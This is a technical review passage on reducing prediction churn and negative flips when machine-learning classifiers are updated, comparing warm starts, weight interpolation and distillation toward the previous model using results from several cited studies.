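Research on repeated training had mostly examined whether a network can still fit new data. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) separates that ability from accuracy on unseen inputs. Its experiments used warm starts on between 10% and 100% of the data, some with wrong labels in the first round. Common methods for keeping a network trainable did little for its accuracy on unseen inputs. Resetting the network worked better but risked discarding useful knowledge. The paper proposes training one network quickly while maintaining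 a second whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's weights.

One explanation for the lost accuracy is memorised noise. A network trained for a long time on few images learns accidental details of each one, such as its background, as well as features that help on other images. Once it classifies those images correctly, their gradients do little to replace the details with more general features. Direction-aware shrinking (DASH), a 2024 method, is based on this explanation. Shrink and perturb scales every weight by the same factor, but DASH compares the weights feeding each neuron with the direction in which the loss gradient would now move them. It shrinks weights more when they are poorly aligned with that direction, on the theory that they hold memorised noise, and preserves those that are well aligned. DASH improved accuracy and training efficiency in image tests.

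Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, locate the problem in the size of the training steps relative to the weights. (Grokking is the sudden improvement on unseen data that some networks show long after they have memorised their training data.) For gradient descent in a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, the quantity that matters is the effective learning rate:

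effective learning rate = learning rate ÷ (length of the weight vector)²

Weights tend to grow during training. If their length doubles, the same learning rate has a quarter of the effect, and the second round of training adjusts the outputs without rebuilding the underlying features. Lyle and colleagues therefore held the weights at their initial length and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. They trained image networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. With their method, final accuracy was the same whichever share came first. In their interpretation, shrink and perturb also makes it easier to leave the old solution, but without raising the learning rate.

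Features changed more in the second round under Lyle and colleagues' method than under ordinary training, as intended. This fits the earlier finding that the best warm-started networks had largely lost their old weights. Lyle and colleagues describe a tradeoff similar to the one between stability and plasticity: a high effective learning rate removes the influence of early data, while a low one allows fine adjustment.

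Han and colleagues try to calculate the best compromise directly. A layer's weight matrix W stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and directions that it nearly flattens carry little information into later training. Their method, FIRE, replaces each matrix with the closest one that stretches all directions equally:

new matrix = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

A matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.2 would stretch both by 1 after the change. The calculation adds less than 1% to training time. Han and colleagues report better results than both plain warm starts and earlier resets on image, language and control tasks. But they measure stability by the distance between weights, and they say stability is useful in their setting mainly because it speeds up learning. Making a weak direction five times stronger can change predictions before training resumes, which shrinking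 does not do in the simple network above.

### Data augmentation and pretrained models

Ash and Adams kept their experiments simple, with a constant learning rate and no data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping, cropping or otherwise altering images so that a network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Some later tests are harsher than a normal update. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), for example, trains on a tenth of CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs before adding the rest, which gives a network plenty of time to memorise the first images.

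*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* repeated the comparison using standard training, including augmentation, and found that warm starts did not reduce accuracy. The result held for training networks from scratch, training foundation models, and fine-tuning pretrained models, which have already learned from a large general collection of data and are then trained further for a particular task.

Accuracy figures from Adam and colleagues also support this. They used augmentation on three image datasets. The warm start was more accurate than the cold start by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on STL-10, but less accurate by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. On FairFace, a dataset of faces for which they list no augmentation, the warm start was less accurate by 2.1 points. The datasets and networks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, but it suggests that the large losses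 of 2019 owed much to how the networks were trained.

Warm starts still produce less accurate models than cold starts in some settings. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues compare the two on ImageNet, with an old model trained on half the images in each class. The warm start reached 75.08% accuracy and the cold start 76.35%. This gap of 1.3 points is much smaller than the 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, but it is still large relative to the update's total gain of 4.9 points.

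For pretrained language models, the best direct evidence comes from *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023), which reports six experiments in updating text classifiers built on RoBERTa. Continuing from the old classifier gave accuracies within 0.3 points of fine-tuning the pretrained RoBERTa again on all the data, and neither method was consistently worse. Even the restarted model gets most of its features from pretraining, so neither model has to learn them from a few hundred examples.

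Pretraining on different data can still hurt when the new task has plenty of its own data. Ash and Adams trained ResNet-18 on one image collection, then continued training on varying amounts of another. Pretraining often helped when the second collection was small, but training from scratch was frequently better beyond some size, and sometimes better at every size when the collections were dissimilar. Ash and Adams could not predict the crossover point. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two in each case, which makes it a reasonable default when a team can't test both.

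### How many negative flips a warm start prevents

Adam and colleagues compared warm starts with other methods on 13 datasets, averaging over ten runs. They reported a method's negative flip rate (NFR) only on datasets where it was at least as accurate as a cold start. Warm starts met that condition on six of the 13.

| | Cold start | Warm start | Distillation | Reduction from warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
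| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.45% | 5.41% | 4.35% | 16% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 12.39% | 10.18% | 6.59% | 18% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.38% | 1.93% | 1.59% | 19% |
| HAR (human activities) | 0.85% | 0.56% | 0.59% | 35% |
| AG News (news topics) | 3.15% | 1.72% | 1.95% | 45% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 6.38% | 3.94% | 4.95% | 38% |

On images, a warm start removed less than a fifth of the negative flips, while distillation removed a third or more. The warm start's modest effect agrees with Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. On the two text collections, the warm start removed about two fifths of the negative flips and did better than distillation. It also did slightly better than distillation on the activity data. It is unclear why a warm start works so much better there than on images. Teams may find it worth trying, since it requires nothing beyond a normal training run and usually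 saves time.

Most of the seven failures look minor. Except on FairFace, the warm start's accuracy was less than 0.4 points below the cold start's, and on census records the gap was only 0.05 points. A team that would accept such a gap might well choose a warm start on some of these datasets, but the published table doesn't include their flip rates.

Yan and colleagues' ImageNet test does report both numbers when accuracy falls. The positive flips below are calculated from their figures. The test uses a version of distillation that gives extra weight to images the old model classified correctly.

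| | Accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 76.35% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| Warm start | 75.08% | 3.28% | 6.94% |
| Cold start with distillation | 75.23% | 2.85% | 6.53% |
| Warm start with distillation | 75.09% | 2.39% | 5.93% |

A warm start alone reduced negative flips by 0.7 points but also reduced positive flips by almost 2 points, which is a poor tradeoff. Distillation from a cold start did better on both accuracy and NFR. However, adding a warm start to distillation reduced negative flips by another 0.46 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points, so the two methods appear to complement each other. When the update added 500 new classes, a warm start without distillation barely changed the NFR, from 8.05% to 7.96%, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

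Fine-tuning the old and new models from the same pretrained network does less to keep predictions stable than starting the new model from the old one. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the same ImageNet network twice to recognise species in the iNaturalist collection, and replacing one of the resulting models with the other produced an NFR of 7.77%. The relative NFR was 32%, about the same as for the two ImageNet networks they had trained separately from scratch.

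### Averaging the old and new weights

A warm start offers no direct control over how far the new model moves from the old one. Schumann and colleagues add such a control after training. They fine-tune the old model on all the data, old and new, and then average each weight of the result with the corresponding old weight:

final weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

This method is called backward-compatible weight interpolation. Setting α = 0 gives the new model, α = 1 gives the old one, and values in between give compromises between the two. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than either model alone.

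They tested the method on three collections of short texts: MASSIVE (virtual assistant requests in 60 categories), Banking77 (banking queries in 77 categories) and AG News (news texts on four topics). One kind of update added examples of existing classes, for instance adding 500 requests to an initial 1,000 in MASSIVE. The other added new classes, for instance adding 13 categories to an initial 47. Each test set had 4,000 texts, and the results are averages over ten runs.

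The comparison included distillation and three methods that hold the weights themselves near their old values, all starting from the old model:

- Prior weight decay pulls every weight toward its old value at each training step.
- Mixout replaces a random selection of weights with their old values at each step.
- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to a weight in proportion to its estimated importance for the old model.

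For each method, Schumann and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept 90% of the accuracy gain on a separate validation set, or 95% when the update added classes. The table gives accuracy and then NFR on the test sets for updates that added examples of existing classes.

| | MASSIVE | Banking77 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 81.8% / 0 | 82.8% / 0 | 85.0% / 0 |
| Fresh start from RoBERTa | 83.4% / 3.3% | 86.2% / 3.0% | 88.0% / 3.4% |
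| Fine-tuned from the old model | 83.2% / 2.8% | 86.3% / 1.6% | 88.3% / 2.4% |
| Distillation | 83.5% / 1.5% | 85.8% / 1.5% | 87.9% / 1.7% |
| Prior weight decay | 83.4% / 2.0% | 85.8% / 1.3% | 88.1% / 1.7% |
| Mixout | 83.0% / 1.8% | 85.8% / 1.4% | 88.4% / 1.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 83.3% / 1.6% | 86.1% / 1.2% | 87.9% / 1.6% |
| Weight interpolation | 83.4% / 1.4% | 85.5% / 0.8% | 88.0% / 1.5% |

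Fine-tuning from the old model alone removed between 15% and 47% of the negative flips that a fresh start caused. Interpolation brought the total reduction to between 56% and 73%. Banking77 had the largest reduction but also the clearest loss of accuracy, at 0.7 points below the fresh start, or about a fifth of what the update had gained. Schumann and colleagues count this as equal accuracy because the confidence intervals just overlap, which is a lenient test.

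Interpolation had the lowest NFR on all three datasets, but its lead was within the margin of error over distillation and elastic weight consolidation on MASSIVE, and over all four other methods on AG News. An appendix to the paper gives, without explanation, higher rates on MASSIVE for Mixout (2.6%) and elastic weight consolidation (2.1%) than the main table does. Those figures would make interpolation's lead on MASSIVE more convincing.

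Results were more mixed when the update added classes. On MASSIVE, interpolation lowered the NFR to 1.4%, from 3.2% for a fresh start, but its accuracy was clearly lower, at 83.2% against 83.9%. On Banking77, elastic weight consolidation did slightly better than interpolation on both measures, with 86.4% accuracy and an NFR of 0.9% against 86.0% and 1.0%. On AG News, fine-tuning from the old model had a higher NFR than a fresh start, 4.2% against 3.5%, and interpolation only lowered it to 3.6%. The old model has never trained on the new classes, so accuracy on them collapses as its share of the interpolated weights grows. The chosen values of α were therefore between 0.1 and 0.35, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 when the classes stayed the same.

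The stronger argument for interpolation is convenience. A team can try many values of α after a single training run, since each needs only a new average and an evaluation. Changing the strength of the three weight-based alternatives requires retraining, and each run takes longer: 1.1 times as long for prior weight decay, 1.6 times for Mixout and 1.9 times for elastic weight consolidation. If users complain about new mistakes after a launch, the team can raise α and redeploy within minutes. It can also interpolate when the old training data is no longer available, though in the tests doing so lowered performance on Banking77 and greatly reduced accuracy when the update added classes.

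### Two variants

A single α treats all weights alike, although some matter much more to the old model's predictions than others. The first variant estimates the importance F of each weight from the Fisher information: the squared gradient of the log-probability that the old model gives to the correct label, added up over the examples and scaled. The average then becomes:

final weight = (α × F × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight) ÷ (α × F + 1 − α)

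With α = 0.5, a weight with F = 3 moves 75% of the way from its new value back to its old one, while a weight with F = 0.25 moves only 20% of the way. This weighting gave slightly better compromises across the full range of α, especially when the update added classes. At the accuracies a team would accept, the benefit was small and inconsistent. For example, when the update added more examples of existing classes on MASSIVE, the NFR was 2.0%, worse than the 1.4% from plain interpolation.

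The second variant fine-tunes several new models from the old one with different random seeds, averages their weights, and interpolates between that average and the old model. Averaging four new models lowered the NFR from 1.4% to 0.9% on MASSIVE and from 1.5% to 1.1% on AG News, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement over plain interpolation was statistically clear in four of the six experiments. Using more than four models added little. Training takes more compute as the number of models rises, but the final classifier is still a single network.

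### Why the averaged models need a shared start

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces an inaccurate network, even if both are accurate, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and adds the two products.

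| | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B are the same except for the order of their neurons, and both return x for every input x. Averaging their weights gives a network that returns zero for every input. Nothing makes independent training runs put matching neurons in the same positions, but fine-tuning the old model keeps most neurons in the same positions and roles.

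Schumann and colleagues mapped the loss between their models on MASSIVE to see this effect. The model fine-tuned from the old one stayed in the same low-loss region, and accuracy remained high along the first part of the straight line back to the old model. The model trained afresh from RoBERTa was three times as far from the old one, and the line between them crossed a region of high loss and low accuracy. The old model and the fresh one had started from the same pretrained weights, but in this case that was not enough to keep them in the same low-loss region. One possible reason is that fine-tuning for a new task usually begins with a random final layer, which can send two runs in different directions.

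Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other's might make it possible to average distant models, but Schumann and colleagues leave this for future work. Reordering would not help a team that changes the network's design, because the old and new models would then have no corresponding weights to average.

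## Distillation toward the previous model

Distillation works even when the new model has a different design, because it uses only the old model's outputs. The team runs the old model once over the training examples and mixes its outputs into the labels. Engineers first used distillation for compression, training a small network to copy a larger and usually better one. In an update, the old model is normally worse than the new one, so copying it too closely limits the improvement.

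### The relabelling rule of 2016

Cormier and colleagues proposed a rule for two-class problems that they call regress to corrected prediction. The label y is +1 or −1, and the old model's output f(x) is a number whose sign gives its predicted class. The rule replaces each label with a new target:

target = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × y, if the old model classified x correctly

target = ε × y, if the old model got x wrong

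Any regression algorithm can then fit the targets, and the sign of its output gives the new prediction. With α = ε = 0.5 and a label of +1, an old output of 0.2 gives a target of 0.6, and any negative old output gives a target of 0.5.

Both parameters lie between 0 and 1. Raising α ties the new model more closely to the old one's correct answers. Lowering ε moves the targets for old mistakes toward zero, the boundary between the classes, so training pushes the new model less strongly to correct them. This reduces churn but also the improvement in accuracy. As long as ε is above zero, every target has the correct sign, so the rule never trains the new model to repeat a mistake.

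A second rule, for classifiers that output probabilities, uses two copies of every example, one labeled +1 and the other −1, with different weights. Cormier and colleagues concentrated on the first rule because the second doubles the training set and reduced churn less in preliminary tests.

Cormier and colleagues also tried to prepare the first version for updates that nobody had planned yet. Before launch, they trained a chain of 30 models, each on a random 80% of the examples with three to seven features removed, and each using the previous model in the chain as its old model. They then trained the launch version on all the data, with the last model in the chain as its old model. They hoped that a model produced by 30 imitation updates would change little in a real update. One reviewer of their paper objected that real updates usually add examples and features, whereas the chain keeps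 both roughly constant.

### Nine updates with the 2016 rule

The main test used three public datasets and three algorithms: ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights), random forests (RF, averages of many decision trees) and support vector machines (SVM). The second version had 1,000 or 2,000 more training examples than the first and three to seven more features. α and ε were both 0.5 throughout. In the table, churn is shown as a fraction of its level in an untreated update, and the win-loss ratio is positive flips divided by negative flips.

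| | Churn, rule alone | Churn, rule and chain | Win-loss ratio, untreated → rule alone | New model's accuracy, untreated → rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao, ridge | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.24 → 1.40 | 93.4% → 93.4% |
| Nomao, RF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.02 → 1.13 | 94.8% → 95.0% |
| Nomao, SVM | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.70 → 2.51 | 95.1% → 95.2% |
| News, ridge | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 65.0% → 65.0% |
| News, RF | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.07 → 1.02 | 65.1% → 64.7% |
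| News, SVM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.17 → 1.26 | 65.4% → 65.4% |
| Twitter, ridge | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.71 → 3.54 | 89.9% → 90.0% |
| Twitter, RF | 0.86 | 0.77 | 1.35 → 1.15 | 96.4% → 96.3% |
| Twitter, SVM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.35 → 1.77 | 96.1% → 96.1% |

Churn fell in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, which is a good result for a method that only edits the labels. But the win-loss ratio fell in three cases, so there the rule prevented a larger share of the corrections than of the new mistakes. The table below combines the ratio with the churn figures to show how many of each the rule prevented in three of the updates, per 100 predictions that the untreated update changed.

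| | Positive flips prevented | Negative flips prevented | Net gain, untreated → rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, SVM | 13 | 17 | 15 → 19 |
| Nomao, ridge | 24 | 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Twitter, RF | 11 | 3 | 15 → 6 |

For the SVM on Twitter, the rule worked as intended. It also gave 100 labelled disagreements an 87% chance of confirming the improvement, up from 42%. For ridge regression on Nomao, which had the largest drop in churn, the rule prevented slightly more corrections than mistakes. For the random forest on Twitter, almost all the changes it prevented were corrections, and the update lost more than half of its gain. Cormier and colleagues give no margin of error for the rule alone, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

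The chain added little. On average it lowered churn to 0.72 of the untreated level, compared with 0.75 for the rule alone, and in six of the nine cases it produced a lower win-loss ratio than the rule alone. It helped most clearly with ridge regression on Twitter. The text of Cormier and colleagues' paper says the chain raised the first version's accuracy by 2.3% there, but the published table shows a rise from 89.7% to 90.1%, or 0.4 points. Reviewers disliked the 30 to 40 extra trainings and suspected that one step might be enough, which the averages support.

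### Distillation as a limit on churn

The reviewers also suggested deciding how much churn is acceptable, then looking for the best model within that limit. Jiang and colleagues credit this approach to Goh and colleagues (2016) and Cotter and colleagues (2019), who added a churn constraint to training. Churn is a count, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it, so it has no useful gradient and training needs a more complicated algorithm. Xie and colleagues limited the negative flip rate instead, either to zero or to a fixed maximum. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), they then relaxed the limit into ordinary training with a distillation term.

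Jiang and colleagues show that the same shortcut works for churn, at least under idealised conditions. Their method replaces each label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × true label + α × old model's probabilities

This rule represents the true label as a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Unlike the 2016 rule, it uses the old model's probabilities even on examples the old model got wrong.

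To see the connection with a churn limit, let gₖ be the old model's probability for class k, hₖ the new model's, and y the correct class. The problem is to minimise the error R while keeping the divergence C between the two models below a limit:

R = average of −log h_y

C = average of Σₖ gₖ log(gₖ ÷ hₖ)

1. Replace the limit with a price. Both R and C are convex in the new model's probabilities, and copying the old model gives C = 0, which is within any positive limit. Standard optimisation theory then guarantees some price μ ≥ 0 at which the solution also minimises R + μC.
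2. Split C into Σ gₖ log gₖ and −Σ gₖ log hₖ. The first part depends only on the old model, so the new model can't affect it and it drops out.
3. What remains is a weighted sum of −log hₖ over the classes. The label contributes a weight of 1 to the correct class, and the old model contributes μgₖ to every class.
4. Divide everything by 1 + μ, which doesn't change the solution, and write α for μ ÷ (1 + μ). The weights become (1 − α) × label + α × gₖ, which is the distillation target.

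A tighter limit on divergence means a heavier penalty and therefore a larger α. At α = 0.5, a unit of divergence counts as much as a unit of error, and at α = 0.9 it counts nine times as much. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the optimal prediction for each input is (1 − α) × p + α × g, where p stands for the true class probabilities.

The proof also relates α to the limit. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities in p and g. Then (1 − α)² times the average of d² must be at most twice the limit. If d is 0.4 for every input and the limit is 0.02, α must be at least 0.5. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, a team can't calculate α this way and has to find it by trial.

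### Gaps between the proof and practice

The divergence C is a soft measure, whereas users notice changes of class. The two can come apart badly, as in these two-class examples:

| Old probabilities | New probabilities | Divergence | Prediction changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.46 | No |

The second change produces more than 500 times as much divergence as the first but doesn't change the prediction. If the old model gave its top two classes nearly equal probabilities on many inputs, many predictions can still flip under a strict limit on divergence.

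Jiang and colleagues' guarantee for real training data also assumes that the class of models is convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of two permitted models always gives another permitted model. Neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this, because a single network generally can't reproduce the average of two others. The guaranteed method partly avoids this problem by training a model for each of several values of α and averaging them to meet the churn limit. In practice, the researchers skip the averaging and return the single most accurate model within the limit. The equivalence is therefore a good reason to try distillation, but it doesn't guarantee a particular amount of churn.

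On theoretical grounds, Jiang and colleagues expect the churn limit to carry over to unseen inputs better than the error does. The old model's probabilities are a less noisy target than the labels because they also reflect how uncertain each case is, whereas a label records only one class.

### When the target teaches an old mistake

Suppose a photograph shows a wolf, and the old model gave "wolf" a probability of 0.3, "dog" 0.6 and "fox" 0.1. The distillation target depends on α as follows:

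| α | Wolf (correct) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The target for "wolf" is 1 − 0.7α and the target for "dog" is 0.6α, so "wolf" stays ahead only if α is below 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Above that value, the new model learns to call this wolf a dog. In general, α must stay below 1 ÷ (1 + gap), where the gap is the old model's probability for its wrong answer minus its probability for the right one. The gap can't exceed 1, so an α below 0.5 keeps the right answer's target highest for any single correctly labelled example.

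However, a model rarely treats each example separately, and the safe range shrinks when similar inputs have different labels. For example, the model can't distinguish between the hundred photographs described earlier, 60 of wolves and 40 of dogs. If the old model gave each of them a 0.7 probability of being a dog, the average target for "wolf" is 0.6 × (1 − α) + 0.3 × α, which falls below one half once α exceeds 1/3. The new model then still labels all hundred as dogs, and the update loses its 60 corrections.

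As α grows, an update therefore loses its corrections a few at a time, starting with those that have weak evidence in the new data or contradict a confident prediction by the old model. This isn't always harmful. If the group contained ten photographs, a six-to-four split could easily be due to chance, and the old answer might be more likely to be right.

Updates that add classes are harder because the old model gives the new classes no probability. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* addresses this by distilling from both the old model and a fresh one trained on all the classes.

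### The comparison with seven other methods

Jiang and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, with 1,000 initial and 1,000 added examples, on many other datasets too. They compared distillation with seven alternatives. Three were cold starts, warm starts, and shrink and perturb. The fourth was a version of the 2016 rule for any number of classes. The other three came from research on making training more repeatable:

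- Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples.
- Label smoothing makes the labels less certain, normally by giving every class a little probability.
- Co-distillation is the paired training on which twin-bootstrap is based.

The paper describes label smoothing as mixing the labels with the old model's predictions. This is probably a mistake, because it would make label smoothing the same as distillation.

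The table gives churn at cold accuracy. A dash means that the method never matched the cold start's accuracy.

| | Cold start | Warm start | 2016 rule | Best of the other four | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 52.01% | 47.57% | 45.75% | 44.61% | 29.13% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32.12% | 26.88% | 25.43% | 26.01% | 22.64% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18.48% | – | 15.75% | 16.52% | 11.90% |
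| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6.68% | – | 5.21% | 5.02% | 4.81% |
| Letters (character features) | 23.01% | 23.15% | 22.04% | 23.06% | 16.92% |
| Adult (census records) | 6.27% | – | 6.62% | 5.78% | 4.39% |

On CIFAR-10, distillation removed 44% of the churn, and the next best method removed 14%. On MNIST, distillation and label smoothing differed by only 0.2 points.

Some of the largest drops in churn are weak evidence of how distillation affects useful models. On a two-class dataset of brain recordings, churn fell from 48% to 2%. Two models guessing at random would disagree half the time, so the cold-started network had probably learned very little. A network that copied the old one could match its accuracy without learning anything either.

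Tests with 10,000 initial examples and 1,000 added ones are closer to a routine update. Distillation still roughly halved churn on three image datasets, from 39.5% to 18.7% on CIFAR-10, 14.3% to 7.4% on SVHN and 13.0% to 6.8% on Fashion-MNIST. The choice of network mattered more than the number of initial examples. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the small CIFAR-10 network with much deeper ResNets, again with 1,000 initial examples, distillation still reduced churn more than the other methods, but only by 7% to 14%.

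### Where distillation did not win

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison across several network sizes and many tasks. The next table shows how often distillation had the lowest churn at cold accuracy.

| Initial training examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | 52% | 84% | not tested |
| MNIST and similar image sets | 48% | 84% | 64% |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
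| Face attributes (CelebA) | 96% | 79% | 91.5% |

With 100 initial examples, distillation often failed to match the accuracy of a cold start at any setting from α = 0.1 to 0.9. This happened with the two smallest networks for classifying film reviews, where label smoothing did better. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the weak old model, which is plausible since the new one has eleven times as much data.

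The distillation results may also reflect a warm start, because the published training code starts a distilled network from the old model's weights by default. That could explain some of the success, since Yan and colleagues found that a warm start and distillation together prevent more negative flips than either does alone. It could also explain some of the failures. On MNIST with 100 initial examples, a plain warm start and distillation each reached cold-start accuracy with only one of five networks. A team whose distilled model falls short on accuracy should therefore try distilling from a cold start before giving up on the method.

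Distillation did best on the face attributes with the smallest initial set, but this apparent exception means little because many of the attributes are rare. For baldness, churn was already below 1% with a cold start, and distillation brought it to between 0% and 0.04%. A model that always predicts "not bald" is accurate on such a task and has no churn, so a good result there is easy to get.

On MNIST and similar datasets with 10,000 initial examples, only label smoothing ever beat distillation, and always by a small margin. On MNIST, one network had a churn of 2.72% with label smoothing and 2.93% with distillation, compared with 4.06% from a cold start. The old model was already accurate in these cases, and label smoothing, which simply made training less erratic, reduced churn as much as copying the old model's predictions did.

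### Why the 2016 rule leaves more churn

The 2016 rule discards the old model's probabilities whenever its top class differs from the label. Jiang and colleagues argue that this introduces a bias, because disagreeing with one label doesn't show that the old model's probabilities were wrong.

Suppose an old model correctly gives each of 100 indistinguishable photographs, 70 of cats and 30 of dogs, a 0.7 probability of being a cat. Distillation leaves the new model at 0.7 for every value of α, because the labels also average 0.7. In the multi-class version of the 2016 rule, α again weights the old model where it agrees with the label, and η replaces ε where it doesn't. With both set to 1, the 70 cat photographs contribute 49 units of weight to "cat" and 21 to "dog", and the 30 dog photographs add 30 more to "dog". The total is 51 for "dog" and 49 for "cat", so the new model classifies every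 photograph as a dog and gets 70 wrong, compared with 30 for the old model.

This example uses extreme settings. With α and η both at 0.5, the totals are 59.5 for "cat" and 25.5 for "dog", or 70% to 30%. The published formula gives the same correct answer whenever η = 1 − α. Jiang and colleagues write that the bias disappears only if the rule gives the old model no weight or the old model is certain of every answer, but it also disappears at these settings. Their search included two of them, and the rule still performed worse than distillation, so the bias can't fully explain the difference.

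They also ran an experiment that moved gradually from distillation to the 2016 rule, using the true label alone for a growing share of the examples that the old model had misclassified. Churn at cold accuracy rose steadily with that share, both for a classifier of phishing websites and for one that judged whether faces were attractive. In the main comparison, the phishing classifier had a churn of 2.91% with distillation and 4.08% with the 2016 rule.

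Part of the reason may be that the score counts corrections as churn, so a method scores better if it repeats the old model's errors, as long as overall accuracy doesn't fall. Distillation preserves some of those errors, while the 2016 rule is designed to remove them all. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better for a team that cares only about negative flips. Yan and colleagues took the opposite approach, giving more weight to the examples that the old model got right.

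### Choosing α

Cormier and colleagues published the most direct evidence on how accuracy varies with α, a curve for an SVM on Nomao. With ε fixed at 0.1, raising α up to 0.8 lowered churn and slightly improved accuracy. Above 0.8, accuracy fell sharply. They attribute the fall to instability in the chain of 30 models included in the test, so a single update might tolerate a higher α. Their theory also predicts a tradeoff, but one reviewer noted that it gives little help in choosing the parameters.

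In practice a team trains a separate model for each candidate value and measures its churn and accuracy. Weight interpolation doesn't require a new training run for each value. Measuring accuracy also requires a large labelled sample. If two of these models differ in correctness on 10% of inputs, a validation set of 1,000 examples gives the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point. That is as large as many of the accuracy differences in this field, so a search over nine values can easily select one that scored best by chance.

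A tolerance fixed in advance limits this kind of selection. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* chose the strength of its agreement penalty on one development dataset, taking the largest value that kept accuracy within two percentage points of ordinary training. This was 300, the highest value on the list. The paper then used 300 on all the other datasets, including the one where accuracy fell by 7.1 points. Tuning the penalty separately for each dataset did at least as well on six of nine and strictly better on four. Although this method doesn't use an old model, α calls for the same caution, because a value that preserves one classifier's accuracy may substantially reduce another's.

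Research on training language models suggests when a high α is reasonable. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the new model's loss hardly varied once the weight on the copied model was above 0.5, and lower weights were better only if the copied model was particularly weak. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that the best weight generally rises with the strength of the copied model, but only up to a point. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the best weight rose from 0.4 to 1.0 as that model trained on more text, then fell to 0.8 at the largest amount. Both studies measured how well the new model learned, not how many predictions changed. Their results are consistent with Jiang and colleagues' failures with 100 initial examples, and suggest using a smaller α when an update adds a lot of data to a poor old model.

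For one simple type of model, the best weight has a formula. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, studied ridge regressions that learn from a mixture of the true labels and an earlier model's predictions on the same data:

best α = (R − C) ÷ D

R is the earlier model's average squared error. C is the average product of the earlier model's errors and the errors of a second model trained only on the earlier model's predictions. D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If R = 1.00, C = 0.95 and D = 0.20, the best α is 0.25, and the error falls from 1.00 to 0.9875. Training only on the earlier model's predictions would raise it to 1.10. Dang and colleagues also show how to estimate the best α from the training data without trying a range of values.

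The formula can give an α above 1 or below 0. A negative α pushes the new model away from the earlier one's predictions, which helps if the earlier model's penalty on large weights was too strong. An update meant to limit churn would never use a negative α, so the α that is best for accuracy can work directly against stability. The formula also assumes that both models learn from the same data, so a team that has added examples still has to find α by training several models.

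## Copying the old model mainly where it was right

An update should keep the old model's correct predictions and change its wrong ones, but ordinary distillation copies both. *Heirloom* (2026), which carries a phone user's personalised model over to a new base model, copies the old outputs this way and corrects fewer old mistakes than retraining on the user's own labels does. A team can also use the labels to identify which training examples the old model got right and treat those examples differently.

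### Extra weight on the old model's correct answers

The simplest method leaves the labels alone and changes how much each example counts:

loss = L + λ × r × L

L is the ordinary loss on an example. The indicator r is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bansal and colleagues call the added term dissonance, and Yan and colleagues use the same rule as a "naive" baseline. Both versions multiply the loss by 1 + λ on examples the old model got right and leave it unchanged on the others.

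The rule never copies a wrong answer, but it can still keep the new model from correcting the old model's mistakes. In the earlier example of a hundred indistinguishable photographs, 60 show wolves and 40 show dogs, and the old model labels them all as dogs. With λ = 1, the 40 dogs count as 80 and outweigh the 60 wolves, so the new model also labels them all as dogs. The same happens for any λ above 0.5.

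Bansal and colleagues tested the penalty with logistic regression models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Small gains in compatibility reduced performance only a little, but high compatibility reduced it more. They also tried copying the old model's probabilities, either on every example or only where it was right. Both versions did worse than the simple penalty on all three tasks. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the old model, which had learned from only 200 examples and gave unreliable probabilities.

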